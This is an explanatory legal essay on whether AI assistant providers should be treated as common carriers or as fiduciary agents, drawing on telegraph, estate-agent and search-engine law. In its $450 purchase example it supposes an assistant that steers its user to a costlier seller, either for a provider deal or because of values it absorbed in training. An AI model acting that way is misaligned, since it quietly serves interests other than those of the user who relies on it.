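# Neutral Conduit or Fiduciary Agent: Two Legal Models for AI Assistants

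## The two models and what each demands

An AI assistant is software that a person uses to get answers or carry out tasks. The company that offers it, its provider, stands between users and much of what they deal with, including the web pages the assistant draws on, the shops it orders from, and the bank whose card it charges. Sometimes a different company, the developer, built the AI model. The law has two old models for businesses that act as intermediaries. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, offers to carry for the public and must serve all comers on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A fiduciary agent, such as a lawyer or a stockbroker, acts for a client and must put that client's interests ahead of its own.

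AI assistants resemble both conduits and agents. Large numbers of people depend on a few providers for access to information, much as they depend on a telephone network. Many of them now also let an assistant book, buy and write on their behalf, which makes it more like a broker. The choice of model affects who may complain, and about what, when an assistant goes wrong.

### Carriers, conduits and the word "neutral"

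U.S. telecommunications law (Title 47 of the U.S. Code, sections 201 and 202) requires every common carrier of interstate messages to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges. It also forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a particular person, class of persons or locality. This wording allows some differences in treatment. A carrier may charge different rates for day and night messages, or for press and government messages. It also doesn't have to serve everyone. "No carrier serves all the public," the U.S. Supreme Court observed in 1916, in a case about a taxicab company that did part of its business only with the guests of certain hotels.

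Courts use a two-part test to decide whether a communications business is a common carrier, which a federal appeals court applied in *Iowa Telecommunications Services, Inc. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (2009). The business must hold itself out to serve all potential users indifferently, and its customers must be able to send content of their own choosing. In that case, the telephone company Sprint had only one customer for the service at issue, a cable company, under a confidential, individually negotiated contract. Sprint still passed because it offered the same service to any company with comparable local lines. A private carrier may choose its clients individually and does not have a common carrier's obligations.

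People who call an intermediary "neutral" can mean that it serves all customers alike, that it neither chooses nor alters what they send, or that it is not liable for what they send. An ordinary telephone company comes close to meeting all three conditions, which is probably why people confuse them. Other businesses meet only some. For example, a private carrier can relay messages unaltered but refuse any client it dislikes, while a railway accepts all customers and is still liable for freight it damages. According to a footnote in the Iowa decision, the common law (law that judges develop case by case) historically held carriers that served the general public to a higher standard of care than other carriers.

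Article 4 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, exempts a "mere conduit" from liability for the information it transmits if the conduit does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. These conditions concern what the service does to content and do not oblige it to accept every customer.

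A provider could therefore offer its assistant to every adult at one price and still be neutral only in how it treats customers. A neutral conduit passes on what others send without choosing or changing it, but an assistant composes its answers. It changes content when it summarises ten web pages, and chooses content when it shows three offers out of forty. Memory is also hard to reconcile with the conduit model. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Categories of intermediary services* allows a mere conduit to store data only for as long as transmission reasonably requires, whereas many assistants keep a user's history for months.

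### Agents, loyalty and care

Software companies use "agent" for a program that acts by itself, but in law the word means a person or firm. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (2011) describes agency as a relationship in which, by mutual consent, one party (the agent) undertakes to act on behalf of another (the principal), subject to the principal's control. An agent differs from an ordinary helper in having the power to change the principal's legal position, which the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) include in their definition. For example, if a purchasing agent orders a hundred chairs within her instructions, her principal owes the price.

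An assistant cannot be an agent in this sense because software is not a legal person, but the company running it might be an agent. Stern and Greenwood draw this distinction in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, and the rest of the argument concerns the provider's status.

Every agent is a fiduciary under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts rely on heavily. Trustees and company directors are also fiduciaries. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) describes a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that call for "single-minded loyalty". According to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, agency differs from other fiduciary relationships because the principal keeps control throughout and can issue new instructions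 midway or dismiss the agent, even where doing so breaks a contract.

The duty of loyalty bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party through its position, dealing with the principal on behalf of the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. As DeMott explains, an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show harm. The agent must hand over the gain, and a court may also take away its commission.

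The duty of care requires an agent to use the skill and diligence that similar agents normally bring to similar work, or more if the agent has claimed special expertise. Suppose an agent has $10,000 to buy a batch of goods. If it buys them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference, it has been disloyal. If it pays $10,000 because it never asked a second supplier, it may have been careless, but it has not been disloyal. Maine's power of attorney statute lists the duties of loyalty and care in separate clauses.

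The duty of care is also easier to limit by contract than the duty of loyalty. DeMott notes that a contract can lower the standard of performance in general terms. Consent to disloyalty is effective only if the principal knows the material facts and agrees to a specific act, or to a specified type of transaction that one would expect in the ordinary course. A clause that denies any fiduciary relationship has no effect if the rest of the agreement creates an agency.

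The table compares the carrier's duties in American communications law with the agent's duties in the Restatement. The carrier's entry on secrecy comes from provisions of Title 47 on intercepted messages and customer records, because sections 201 and 202 do not deal with secrecy.

| | Common carrier | Fiduciary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may it turn away? | Only people it has reasonable grounds to refuse | Anyone: agency needs the agent's consent, and the agent can resign by giving notice |
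| Whose interest governs? | Its own, within the rules on fair charges and equal treatment | The principal's |
| May it profit from a conflict of interest? | Yes, provided it gives nobody an undue preference | No, unless the principal gives informed consent |
| Who answers for errors? | The carrier for faults in carriage; generally the sender for content | The principal to outsiders, for acts within the agent's authority; the agent to the principal, for carelessness or for exceeding that authority |
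| What must it keep secret? | The messages it carries and its customers' records | The principal's confidential information, which it may not exploit for itself either |

Both columns include some duty of care. Only the agent owes loyalty.

### A purchase at $450

Riedl and Desai (2025) illustrate the difference with an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A user asks an assistant to buy an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item under budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

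If the provider is the user's agent, this is a plain breach of loyalty. The budget is no defence, because the instruction to stay under $500 limited the agent's authority but did not waive the user's interest in paying less. If the seller paid the provider $40, the user could pursue the whole amount despite losing only $25, because an agent must give up what it gained from the breach. The secret payment would still have been wrongful if both sellers had charged $450 and the user had lost nothing. The same purchase would be lawful with the user's proper consent, but the provider would first have to disclose the payment and the $425 offer, since that offer plainly bears on the decision. A line in the terms of service such as "we may earn commissions" seems insufficient.

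If the assistant missed the $425 offer because it searched badly, the claim is instead about care, and depends on what a competent agent would have found. Riedl and Desai also imagine an assistant that prefers a more expensive seller because of that seller's commitment to ending animal cruelty, a value the assistant picked up in training. They count this as a failure of loyalty even though no one made a secret payment, because the user has paid for somebody else's priorities.

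The carrier model applies to the provider only by analogy, because Title 47 does not regulate shopping. Under that model, the rule against undue preference protects the seller at $425 if the provider refused that seller the terms it gave its rival. But if the provider sells priority to every seller at one published rate, it has treated sellers alike. It has also treated users alike, since it would send each of them to the $450 shop. The carrier's duties therefore give the user no obvious ground to complain about overpaying. A strict conduit would avoid the problem by passing on both offers and leaving the choice to the user. That protects the user but doesn't do the job the user asked for.

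Scholars disagree about whether existing law makes the provider an agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that American common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty by itself, because agency requires the principal to have direct control. It finds no current requirement that providers or developers disclose conflicts of interest, and it calls for legislation. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) argues that courts can already find a fiduciary duty case by case, based on how a company markets and designs its assistant and how much users actually rely on it.

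The nearest decided case is English, and at first sight its reasoning favours the provider. In *Hopcraft*, car dealers arranged finance for their customers, and lenders paid them commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. The UK Supreme Court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. It reasoned that everyone was dealing at arm's length, that the dealer obviously wanted to sell a car, and that an offer to find a good finance deal was not a promise of selfless loyalty.

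The comparison with car dealers is imperfect. The dealers had no authority to commit customers to a contract, while an assistant that checks out with the user's card does commit the user. Car buyers can also see that the dealer has a stake in the sale, which may not be apparent to someone using an independent company's shopping assistant. The comparison is stronger where the provider is itself a retailer. One of the customers, Mr Johnson, still recovered the commission under a consumer credit statute that lets courts remedy unfair relationships. The commission was 25% of the sum lent, and the paperwork had falsely suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders. So users may have a remedy for a hidden payment even where no one owes them a fiduciary duty.

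### Other postures for a provider

A provider can decline both of the rival roles, carrier and fiduciary agent. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, draws on Diana Stern's work to set out three possible relationships between provider and user. The provider may be a fiduciary, a "technology provider" that supplies a tool and leaves the user with all the risk, or a contractor whose duties are whatever the contract specifies.

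A technology provider can even claim that users themselves take every action and that it supplies only access and infrastructure, a position Greenwood and Stern (2025) expect some companies to try. This sounds like a conduit, but it claims the conduit's freedom from liability without accepting a carrier's duty to serve, and without necessarily leaving content alone. In the $450 case, it would mean that the user chose the more expensive seller without ever seeing the other one. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that vendors still accept minimal risk for how their products perform. It considers this defensible, up to a point, when customers knew they had to check the output, but much harder to justify when the software is sold on the basis that nobody needs to check.

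If the provider is a contractor, the result depends on what it promised. It has kept a promise to buy the item for under $500, but not a promise to find the lowest price. Faegre Drinker compares such arrangements to outsourcing, where the supplier normally backs its staff's work with warranties and agreed service levels. Calling the provider an independent contractor is not decisive if it in fact acts for the user and under the user's control, since courts look at the actual relationship. Stern and Greenwood mention another option, in which the provider brings in a third company to serve as the user's legal agent, much as some payment firms already take on liability for sales of other companies' goods.

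Two more postures, publisher and product maker, come from outside the workshop's list. A publisher selects and arranges material, may refuse whatever it likes, and is legally responsible for what it prints. If the assistant is a publisher, the $450 offer is a recommendation, and the natural objection is that somebody paid for it. Under US federal guidelines, endorsements should disclose such connections. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover assistants, but cannot tell how regulators will enforce them when the software acts alone. A product maker is legally responsible for defective design and missing warnings. This model suits an assistant that gives dangerous instructions better than one that costs its user $25, because American product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage, and leaves most purely financial losses to contract law.

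## Telegraph companies and estate agents: how older law sorted intermediaries, 1860 to the 1990s

Courts had to classify intermediaries long before software existed. When a telegraph operator garbled a message and somebody lost money, judges had to decide whether the company was a carrier, the sender's agent or something else. A century later, American regulators and legislatures faced a related problem with estate agents, many of whom helped buyers while owing their loyalty to sellers.

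### The common callings

From the late Middle Ages, English judges required people in certain trades to serve anyone who asked and could pay. Innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods followed a "common calling", where "common" meant open to the public. An innkeeper with an empty bed could not turn a traveller away. In his dissent in *Lane v Cotton* (1701), a case about government bills that went missing from a letter in the post, Chief Justice Holt said that a traveller could sue a smith who refused to shoe his horse.

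One justification for the duty to serve everyone was need. A traveller who reached a river at dusk had only one ferry to choose from, and without the duty the ferryman could charge any price or refuse to take him. The other justification was the public offer, since a man who hung out an inn sign invited strangers to plan their journeys around it. If five inns stand on one street, only the public offer explains why each must take every guest. English barristers also have many competitors, and they still work under a comparable obligation called the cab-rank rule.

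Carriers had a duty to serve, and they also had to pay for goods they lost, even if they had taken every precaution, unless an act of God or a public enemy caused the loss. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1894) explains this strictness by the risk of theft, since carriers and innkeepers had "peculiar opportunities for embezzling the goods or for collusion with thieves". The rule spared merchants from having to prove what had happened to goods that vanished on the road, which they could rarely do.

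A neutral carrier therefore owed its customers a great deal, but not loyalty. It could carry two rival merchants' cloth to the same market in the same cart, and it had no duty to warn either of them that prices there had collapsed.

### Garbled telegrams

Telegraph companies had the carrier's duty to serve. English statutes opened the lines to "all persons alike, without favor or preference", according to *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams*, an article from the 1860s. An Indiana statute required companies to send messages impartially and in the order they arrived, and a customer could collect $100 if the company neglected or postponed their message.

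It was much less clear whether telegraph companies also had the carrier's strict liability, because a telegram was copied along the way rather than carried like a parcel. One operator read the customer's handwriting and tapped it out in code, another wrote down what he heard, and on long routes relay stations did the same again. Companies protected themselves with terms printed on the message form. For an extra half of the usual price, the company would telegraph the message back to the first office for comparison. A customer who didn't pay for this "repetition" could recover no more than the price of the telegram, even if the company's staff had been careless.

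In 1858, Scientific American's *Decision in a Telegraphic Case* reported an early dispute over these terms in Kentucky. A. E. Camp had telegraphed an order for whisky at fifteen cents, but the price arrived as sixteen. Judge Logan ruled for the company and warned that applying the law of carriers to telegraphs without qualification would be "delusive and dangerous". The magazine disagreed, pointing out that the law held railways responsible for baggage even when they announced that it travelled at the owner's risk. It also argued that customers had no control over a message once they handed it over, while the company had complete control. Kentucky's highest court nevertheless upheld the printed term because it did not excuse the company from responsibility but "only fixes the price of that responsibility".

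In November 1855 Robert Le Roy of New York telegraphed a Philadelphia florist, Andrew Dryburg, for "two hand bouquets", one at $5 and one at $10. The operator read "hand" as "hund", assumed it meant "hundred" and sent that instead. Dryburg cut and bought a large quantity of expensive flowers. He also telegraphed back to ask what the two hundred bouquets were for and learned of the mistake that evening, but by then he had lost money. A jury awarded him $100 against the telegraph company.

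The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the award in 1860. Justice Woodward, in *New York & Washington Printing Telegraph Co. v. Dryburg*, accepted that telegraph companies, unlike carriers, do not insure what customers entrust to them. But he said that one of their plainest duties was to send the message they had received, and this operator had changed it. The printed terms did not protect the company, because Dryburg had no way of knowing whether Le Roy had paid for a repetition. The trial judge had noticed that a repetition would not have helped anyway, because the operator misread the handwriting before sending the message, so the copy that came back would have matched what he sent.

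The judges reached the same result but disagreed about whose agent the company was. The trial judge thought it was not Le Roy's agent, because Le Roy had no right to supervise its work. Woodward had no doubt that it was Le Roy's agent, and was inclined to call it the "common agent" of sender and recipient. He reasoned that even if the company was Le Roy's agent alone, it was liable to third parties for harm it actively caused.

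A telegraph company could act as agent for both buyer and seller without harm, despite the apparent conflict of interest, because it advised neither side and had no stake in the price.

The English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870) concerned whether a garbled order binds the person who sent it. Pape had discussed buying up to fifty rifles, then telegraphed an order for three. The telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three", and Henkel took the message as an order for the whole lot and shipped fifty.

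The court held that Pape owed for three rifles. Its reasoning, quoted by Judge Phillips (1927) in a later American case, *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co*, was that the post office, which by then ran the telegraph, was an agent only for transmitting messages in the sender's own terms. Pape had never authorised an order for fifty, so there was no contract for fifty. That left Henkel with forty-seven unwanted rifles, although he had only believed the telegram he received. He had little prospect of recovering from the telegraph service, because a year earlier, in *Playford v United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Co*, another English court had refused to let the receiver of a garbled message sue.

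Maine's highest court placed the loss differently in 1887. Ayer, a lumber dealer in Bangor, telegraphed a Philadelphia customer an offer of 800,000 laths, thin strips of wood, at "two ten", meaning $2.10 a thousand. The telegram arrived without the word "ten", and the customer accepted what looked like an offer at $2. Ayer shipped at that price, although both had discovered the error by then.

In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, Justice Emery admitted that any rule would be hard on somebody innocent. He held that the party who chose to use the telegraph should bear the loss, because commerce would slow badly if people could not act on the telegrams they received, though a receiver with reason to suspect an error might have to investigate first. Ayer was bound to sell at $2 a thousand, but he could recover the missing ten cents a thousand from the company, a total of $80 plus interest.

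Western Union relied on its printed terms, and Emery declared them void. He described telegraph companies as "quasi public servants" that had received valuable privileges from the public, and he asked why they should charge extra to guard against their own negligence. He held them liable only for negligence, not strictly liable as carriers were. But Western Union had not explained the missing word, so the court presumed that it was at fault.

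In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent a coded telegram to his buyer in Kansas. In their private code "bay" meant "I have bought", but the telegram arrived with "buy". The two words differ by one dot in the telegraph alphabet. The buyer, who had orders to stop and wait for instructions, bought some 300,000 pounds of wool. Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers. He had paid $1.15 for the telegram, but not the extra 58 cents or so to have it repeated.

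The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could recover no more than the $1.15. Telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike, it said, "but they are not common carriers". A carrier holds goods that it could steal and whose value it can find out, whereas a telegraph company handles only words, which nobody can embezzle and whose importance only the sender knows. The Court read the printed terms as a price list, with a basic rate for messages sent at the customer's risk and a higher rate for those sent at the company's. It also gave a reason that did not depend on the terms. Damages for breach of contract cover losses that both sides could have anticipated when they made the contract, and the company could not anticipate the loss from a message in a code it could not read.

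### What the labels decided

Whether telegraph companies counted as common carriers mattered less to these customers than the amount of argument about it suggests. As full common carriers, they would have been liable even for errors that nobody could have prevented. But most of the errors in these cases looked preventable, and even a real carrier could agree on a limit to what it would pay. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a case in which a railway negligently killed a racehorse worth $15,000 but owed only the $200 stated in the shipping contract. Emery struck down Western Union's limit without needing to call the company a carrier, relying on the public nature of its business and its control over its own staff.

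The agency label mattered more, because it could determine whether a garbled offer bound its sender. Many early American courts treated the telegraph company as the sender's agent and held the sender to the message as delivered. English courts also called the company an agent, but one authorized to transmit only the sender's exact words, so a garbled message did not bind the sender. Later American courts increasingly reached the same result by holding that the company was not the sender's agent in the ordinary sense.

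*Cowin* shows that a sender who was not bound by a garbled telegram could lose its claim for damages as a result. A steel supplier telegraphed a bid of $29,100 for part of a school building in Duluth, and the builder received it as $25,100. The supplier later agreed to do the work for $25,600, found that it cost about $27,600, and sued Western Union for the difference. Phillips held that Western Union was an independent contractor and "a common carrier of intelligence for hire", which owed duties to both sender and receiver. The garbled bid had therefore never bound the supplier. This meant that the supplier had taken the contract voluntarily, so the appeals court overturned the trial court's award of $2,009.46.

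These cases suit an AI assistant that mangles a clear instruction, such as one that orders two hundred chairs when its user asked for two. The user, the provider and the shop are then roughly in the positions of Le Roy, the telegraph company and Dryburg, and the questions are whether the order binds the user and who pays for the chairs. The cases help much less when the user complains that the assistant chose badly. The operator in *Dryburg* was at fault because he used his own judgment about what the message ought to say. People use assistants largely because they want them to exercise judgment, whereas telegraph companies did not offer to choose a florist for the sender.

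### Whose side was the broker on?

Estate agents do offer judgment. In the United States, a person selling a house typically hires a licensed broker, who lists it in a database shared with other local brokers. A second broker may then bring the buyer, and the two traditionally split a commission that the seller pays from the proceeds. Until the early 1990s, the standard rules of these databases made the second broker a subagent of the seller. That broker might spend weekends driving a couple from house to house, learn what they could afford and draft their offer, while owing loyalty to the seller. If the couple mentioned that they could pay $10,000 more, the broker was supposed to tell the seller.

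In *Residential Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (1983), staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the main U.S. consumer protection agency, reported that more than 70% of surveyed buyers who had bought through such a broker mistakenly believed that the broker represented them.

The buyers' mistake was reasonable. The broker helped them every weekend, but the broker's legal position came from an agreement between other people, which the buyers had not signed and probably never saw. The survey measured what buyers believed and not what the belief cost them, so it does not show how many overpaid. It does give reason to doubt that users of AI assistants will do better. An assistant that remembers its user's budget and talks like a helpful friend sends much the same signals, whoever pays its provider. A provider that does not intend to be the user's agent can't assume that users will realize this.

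Many states responded by requiring brokers to tell customers whom they represented. Buyers also began to hire their own brokers, who legally represented them, but this left open how hard a broker works for its client.

The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson tested this in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). They compared nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, including about 3,300 in which estate agents sold their own homes and so kept the gain from a higher price. After adjusting for each house's location and features, including how the listing described it, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than comparable clients' houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

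Commissions may explain this. Suppose the total commission is 6% of the price. After the buyer's and seller's sides split it and each firm takes its share, the seller's agent may keep about 1.5%. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7% is $11,100. The owner would keep more than $10,000 of that, but the estate agent would get less than $170 for another week and a half of work, so the agent has a financial incentive to recommend the first decent offer.

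Estate agents may also keep their houses in better condition than their clients do, or be more patient sellers, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. But Levitt and Syverson found a wider gap where agents had a bigger advantage in information, for instance on streets where the houses differ a lot and a seller learns little from the neighbours' sale prices. Better upkeep would not obviously produce that pattern.

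The estate agent already owed these clients full loyalty. Advising them to accept a decent early offer involves no bribe or secret, and few of them could prove that the advice was bad. If Levitt and Syverson are right, sellers received several thousand dollars less than they could have for an ordinary house, despite this long-established duty. The same duty, on its own, is unlikely to protect users better when a provider earns a commission on what its assistant buys.

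### The transaction broker

A brokerage that represents both the seller and the buyer of the same house is a dual agent. The common law allows this if both clients give informed consent, even though the seller wants a high price, the buyer wants a low one, and no broker can press for both. In *Dismuke v. Edina Realty* (1993), a Minnesota trial court held that a large brokerage had breached its duties to sellers because its disclosure form, though it complied with the state's statute, did not explain the conflict well enough for their consent to be informed.

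Legislatures in several states dealt with the problem by creating a role that does not carry full loyalty. Colorado, which passed its law in 1993, calls it the "transaction broker". Such a broker may help one side or both with communication, negotiation, contract terms and closing, but is not the agent or advocate of either. The broker must still use reasonable skill and care, pass on offers promptly, account for money it handles and disclose serious problems it knows about. It may not reveal that the buyer would pay more, that the seller would take less, or why either of them wants the deal. Florida's version adds an express duty to deal honestly and fairly, and includes a warning to customers that they are giving up their right to undivided loyalty. Florida bans dual agency but lets a transaction broker assist both parties.

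Under the old rules, a subagent had to tell the seller that the couple could go $10,000 higher. A buyer's agent has to keep that secret and try to get the house for less. A transaction broker also has to keep it, but has no duty to negotiate a lower price and must not tell the couple if the seller is desperate.

A transaction broker is neither a conduit nor a fiduciary, because it gives advice and negotiates, which a telegraph company never did, and it can serve both sides in a way that would be disloyal in an ordinary agent. Colorado and Florida created this role by keeping some of an agent's duties and dropping others. A legislature could do the same for AI assistants, for example by requiring honesty, care and confidentiality from every provider and full loyalty only from those that promise it.

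The transaction broker role calls for some caution because it suits brokerages so well. A firm can keep both halves of the commission without the legal risks of dual agency. Florida law now presumes that a broker is a transaction broker unless the customer and the broker agree otherwise in writing, so a customer who never raises the subject gets the weaker duties. The new label is also unlikely to end the confusion that the Federal Trade Commission's staff found in 1983, since a transaction broker who spends the weekend showing houses looks just like a buyer's agent. A transaction broker who earns a commission only when a sale closes also still has good reason to prefer a quick deal.

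## Search engines as conduit, editor or adviser, 1996 to 2014

Telegraph law dealt mostly with messages garbled in transmission. The problem for early online services was defamatory messages that arrived exactly as written. American and European lawmakers both freed many intermediaries from liability for other people's words, but on very different conditions.

### Immunity without neutrality

American libel law is harder on publishers than on distributors. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had made the statement itself, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was circulating. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a newsstand because CompuServe had no editorial control over a publication it carried. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court held that Prodigy, a similar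 service, was a publisher. Prodigy used screening software and "Board Leaders" to delete offensive posts, and the court saw this as editorial control over everything that stayed up.

The two decisions gave companies good reason to moderate nothing. Congress wanted to encourage moderation, as Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, an overview written for its members. In 1996 Congress enacted a rule that nobody who runs an "interactive computer service" shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

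The main rule protects a defendant only if it provides or uses such a service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. Even then, the statute does not block some actions, including federal criminal prosecutions and intellectual property claims.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) made the protection very broad. An unknown user advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran received threats and complained to America Online, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one appeared. He argued that the company was at least a distributor and so became liable once he told it about the posts. The appeals court disagreed, reading the statute as barring claims over a publisher's traditional decisions, including whether to publish, withdraw or alter content.

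Section 230 therefore gives a website a telephone company's freedom from liability for what its customers say. Unlike a telephone company, the website may refuse customers, rank their posts and delete the ones it dislikes. Congress passed the statute to protect companies that intervene in this way, though people sometimes describe it as a reward for neutrality.

European law does make this freedom depend on neutral handling. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 created the category of mere conduit, which is now in Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The exemption covers only information that a customer provides, and a service loses it if it starts the transmission, chooses the receiver or alters the content.

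### An assistant under the two rules

An assistant that answers questions probably meets the condition that the provider not start the transmission, because the user asks first. The case is harder if the assistant notices a delayed flight and writes to the hotel without a new request. The provider could say that the user's standing instruction started the message, but the assistant decided that a message was needed.

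The condition about the receiver gives a similar result. An assistant that answers a question does not choose the receiver, because the answer goes back to the person who asked. But an assistant told to find a plumber and ask for a quote does choose who receives the message.

Assistants compose their answers, so most of what they do fails the condition against selecting or modifying information. Even an assistant that only quotes web pages word for word has selected the passages. An assistant could meet the condition when it sends a dictated message unchanged to a recipient the user names, but not if it softens the tone first.

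Europe's liability exemption for hosting also does little to protect providers of AI assistants. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office, it covers information that a customer provides and asks the host to store. That describes a document the user uploads better than an answer the assistant composes. A provider outside these exempt categories is not automatically liable for a bad answer, since the claimant must still show that the provider broke some other law.

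Section 230 is more lenient, because a service may select and edit if someone else supplied the harmful information. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that it covers AI that aggregates existing material, even defamatory material, as a search engine does. EFF thinks the protection ends where the AI fabricates the harmful content, and sees a large grey area in outputs that blend the user's input with the AI's own. Justice Neil Gorsuch drew a similar line in a U.S. Supreme Court hearing, saying that AI produces content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" (quoted by GZERO Media). If an assistant accurately repeats a false accusation from a news site, its provider has a reasonable claim to immunity, but if the assistant invents the accusation by merging two people with the same name, the accusation has no other author. Courts began to rule on AI-written answers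 only in the 2020s.

### Websites, engines and users

Search engines had immunity for the contents of the pages they listed, but that left open what they owed anybody when they ranked those pages. By 2013 Google handled two-thirds of American searches and more than 90% of those in many European countries. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, and the travel company Expedia complained that Google put its own local listings and flight results above theirs.

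The law professor James Grimmelmann wrote about this dispute in *Speech Engines* (2014) and in a shorter piece in Communications of the ACM, *What to Do About Google?*. *What to Do About Google?* describes a hypothetical French restaurant, Le Snoot, that drops from first to hundredth in a search for nearby restaurants, while Dave's Diner moves to the top.

The case for treating a search engine as a conduit starts from Le Snoot's loss. Few people will find a restaurant that search engines have dropped, just as nobody could call it if the telephone company cut its line. Supporters of "search neutrality" therefore wanted search engines to have a duty like the telephone company's. Unlike a telephone company, which can connect every caller, a search engine can't treat all websites identically, because only one result can come first. Supporters instead asked search engines to rank websites fairly,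 which requires some idea of the rank each one deserves.

The editor theory starts from the search engine's freedom to choose. A magazine's staff decide which stories to run and where, and a government may not overrule them because it prefers another cover. Google's engineers make similar judgements when they adjust the ranking formula. On this theory, Le Snoot has no more grounds for complaint than a restaurant left out of a guidebook.

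Grimmelmann prefers to see the search engine as an adviser, like a hotel concierge. A restaurant called Le Snoot may be the best in town but still be the wrong recommendation for a vegan or someone who wants a grilled cheese sandwich. He objects that both rival theories treat users as a passive audience, although they come looking for something. In his view, the law should secure users' access to high-quality search engines that are loyal to them. This would not give websites a right to a place in the results. A law that forced Le Snoot back to the top would make the engine less useful to people who want something else.

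Grimmelmann's division between the theories is a little too neat. Goldman, in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, had defended the engines' freedom to rank partly because he thought bias came from tailoring results to users and benefited them. Both he and Grimmelmann care about users, but they disagree about whether the law should step in when an engine stops serving them.

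### When a ranking is wrongful

Grimmelmann's test for a wrongful ranking is whether the search company was honest. People want different things from the same search, so a court has no correct list to compare with the company's. It can still ask whether the company gave users the results it believed they would find most relevant. His blog post *Speech Engines Goes Gold* describes the wrong as "deliberately underplaying its hand".

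Suppose Google's own tests show that most people who search for flights like its flight tool better than a link to Expedia. Google is allowed to rank the tool first, even though Google profits and Expedia suffers. But if the tests show that people prefer Expedia and Google still ranks its own tool first, it is deceiving them about which result it thinks is best. Neither case requires a judge to decide which service is better.

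The same principle applies to undisclosed payments that determine the ranking. A concierge who sends every guest to Le Snoot because the chef secretly gave him cash has betrayed them, even if the food is excellent. The Federal Trade Commission warned search engines about undisclosed paid listings in 2002.

This loyalty is much weaker than an ordinary agent's. Grimmelmann allows a search company to have a financial interest in its own recommendation as long as the company honestly believes the recommendation is the most relevant. In the earlier example of the $450 purchase, his test would catch a provider that knew the user would want the cheaper offer. The test would be less useful if the assistant had learned in training to favor the expensive seller, because it is possible that nobody at the provider acted dishonestly.

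Regulators split over Google. In January 2013 the Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation, finding that the changes competitors objected to could plausibly count as improvements for users. Grimmelmann approved because he thought the Commission had been right to look for deception. The European Commission at first considered a settlement based on clearer labels and links to rivals, but in June 2017 it fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service and demoting competitors (Whitney 2018, *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*). This was a competition case, and the complaint about demoted rivals resembles the conduit theory more than the adviser theory.

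### *Zhang v. Baidu*

The editor theory did best in American courts. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, eight New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, alleging that it deliberately excluded their work, and other material on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, from its results in the United States. They asked for $16 million, partly under civil rights laws that require businesses open to the public to serve people equally. These laws are related to the older duty of innkeepers to take in every traveller.

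Judge Jesse Furman dismissed *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* in March 2014, relying on two U.S. Supreme Court decisions about free speech under the First Amendment. One struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The other let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey, although they had not designed the floats and were not very selective about who marched. Furman saw a search engine's choice of what to show, and where, as a similar editorial judgement, even though software produced the results, because engineers had built their judgements into it.

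The writers' strongest precedent, which they did not cite, was a 1994 Supreme Court decision that applied a less demanding test to rules requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Furman gave three reasons why it would not have helped them. Cable companies passed on whole channels unedited, while the writers' own complaint described Baidu as choosing what to exclude. A cable company could shut a station out of people's homes, but Baidu's users could switch to Google or Bing with a click. Finally, the cable rules did not depend on what the stations said, whereas the writers wanted a court to penalise Baidu for disfavouring particular political ideas.

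The writers had to allege that Baidu excluded them on purpose, because otherwise they had little to complain about. But that allegation also made Baidu look like an editor, so on this reasoning, more deliberate political bias gave Baidu a stronger defence.

Furman declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects every search engine from suits over its results, or whether an engine could be liable for false statements about its methods or results. He also thought the weaker protection for commercial speech would presumably apply to advertisements, and might apply to results that an engine shows to advance its own commercial interests. A provider that steers shoppers for a commission would therefore find it harder to rely on his ruling than one that leaves out political articles.

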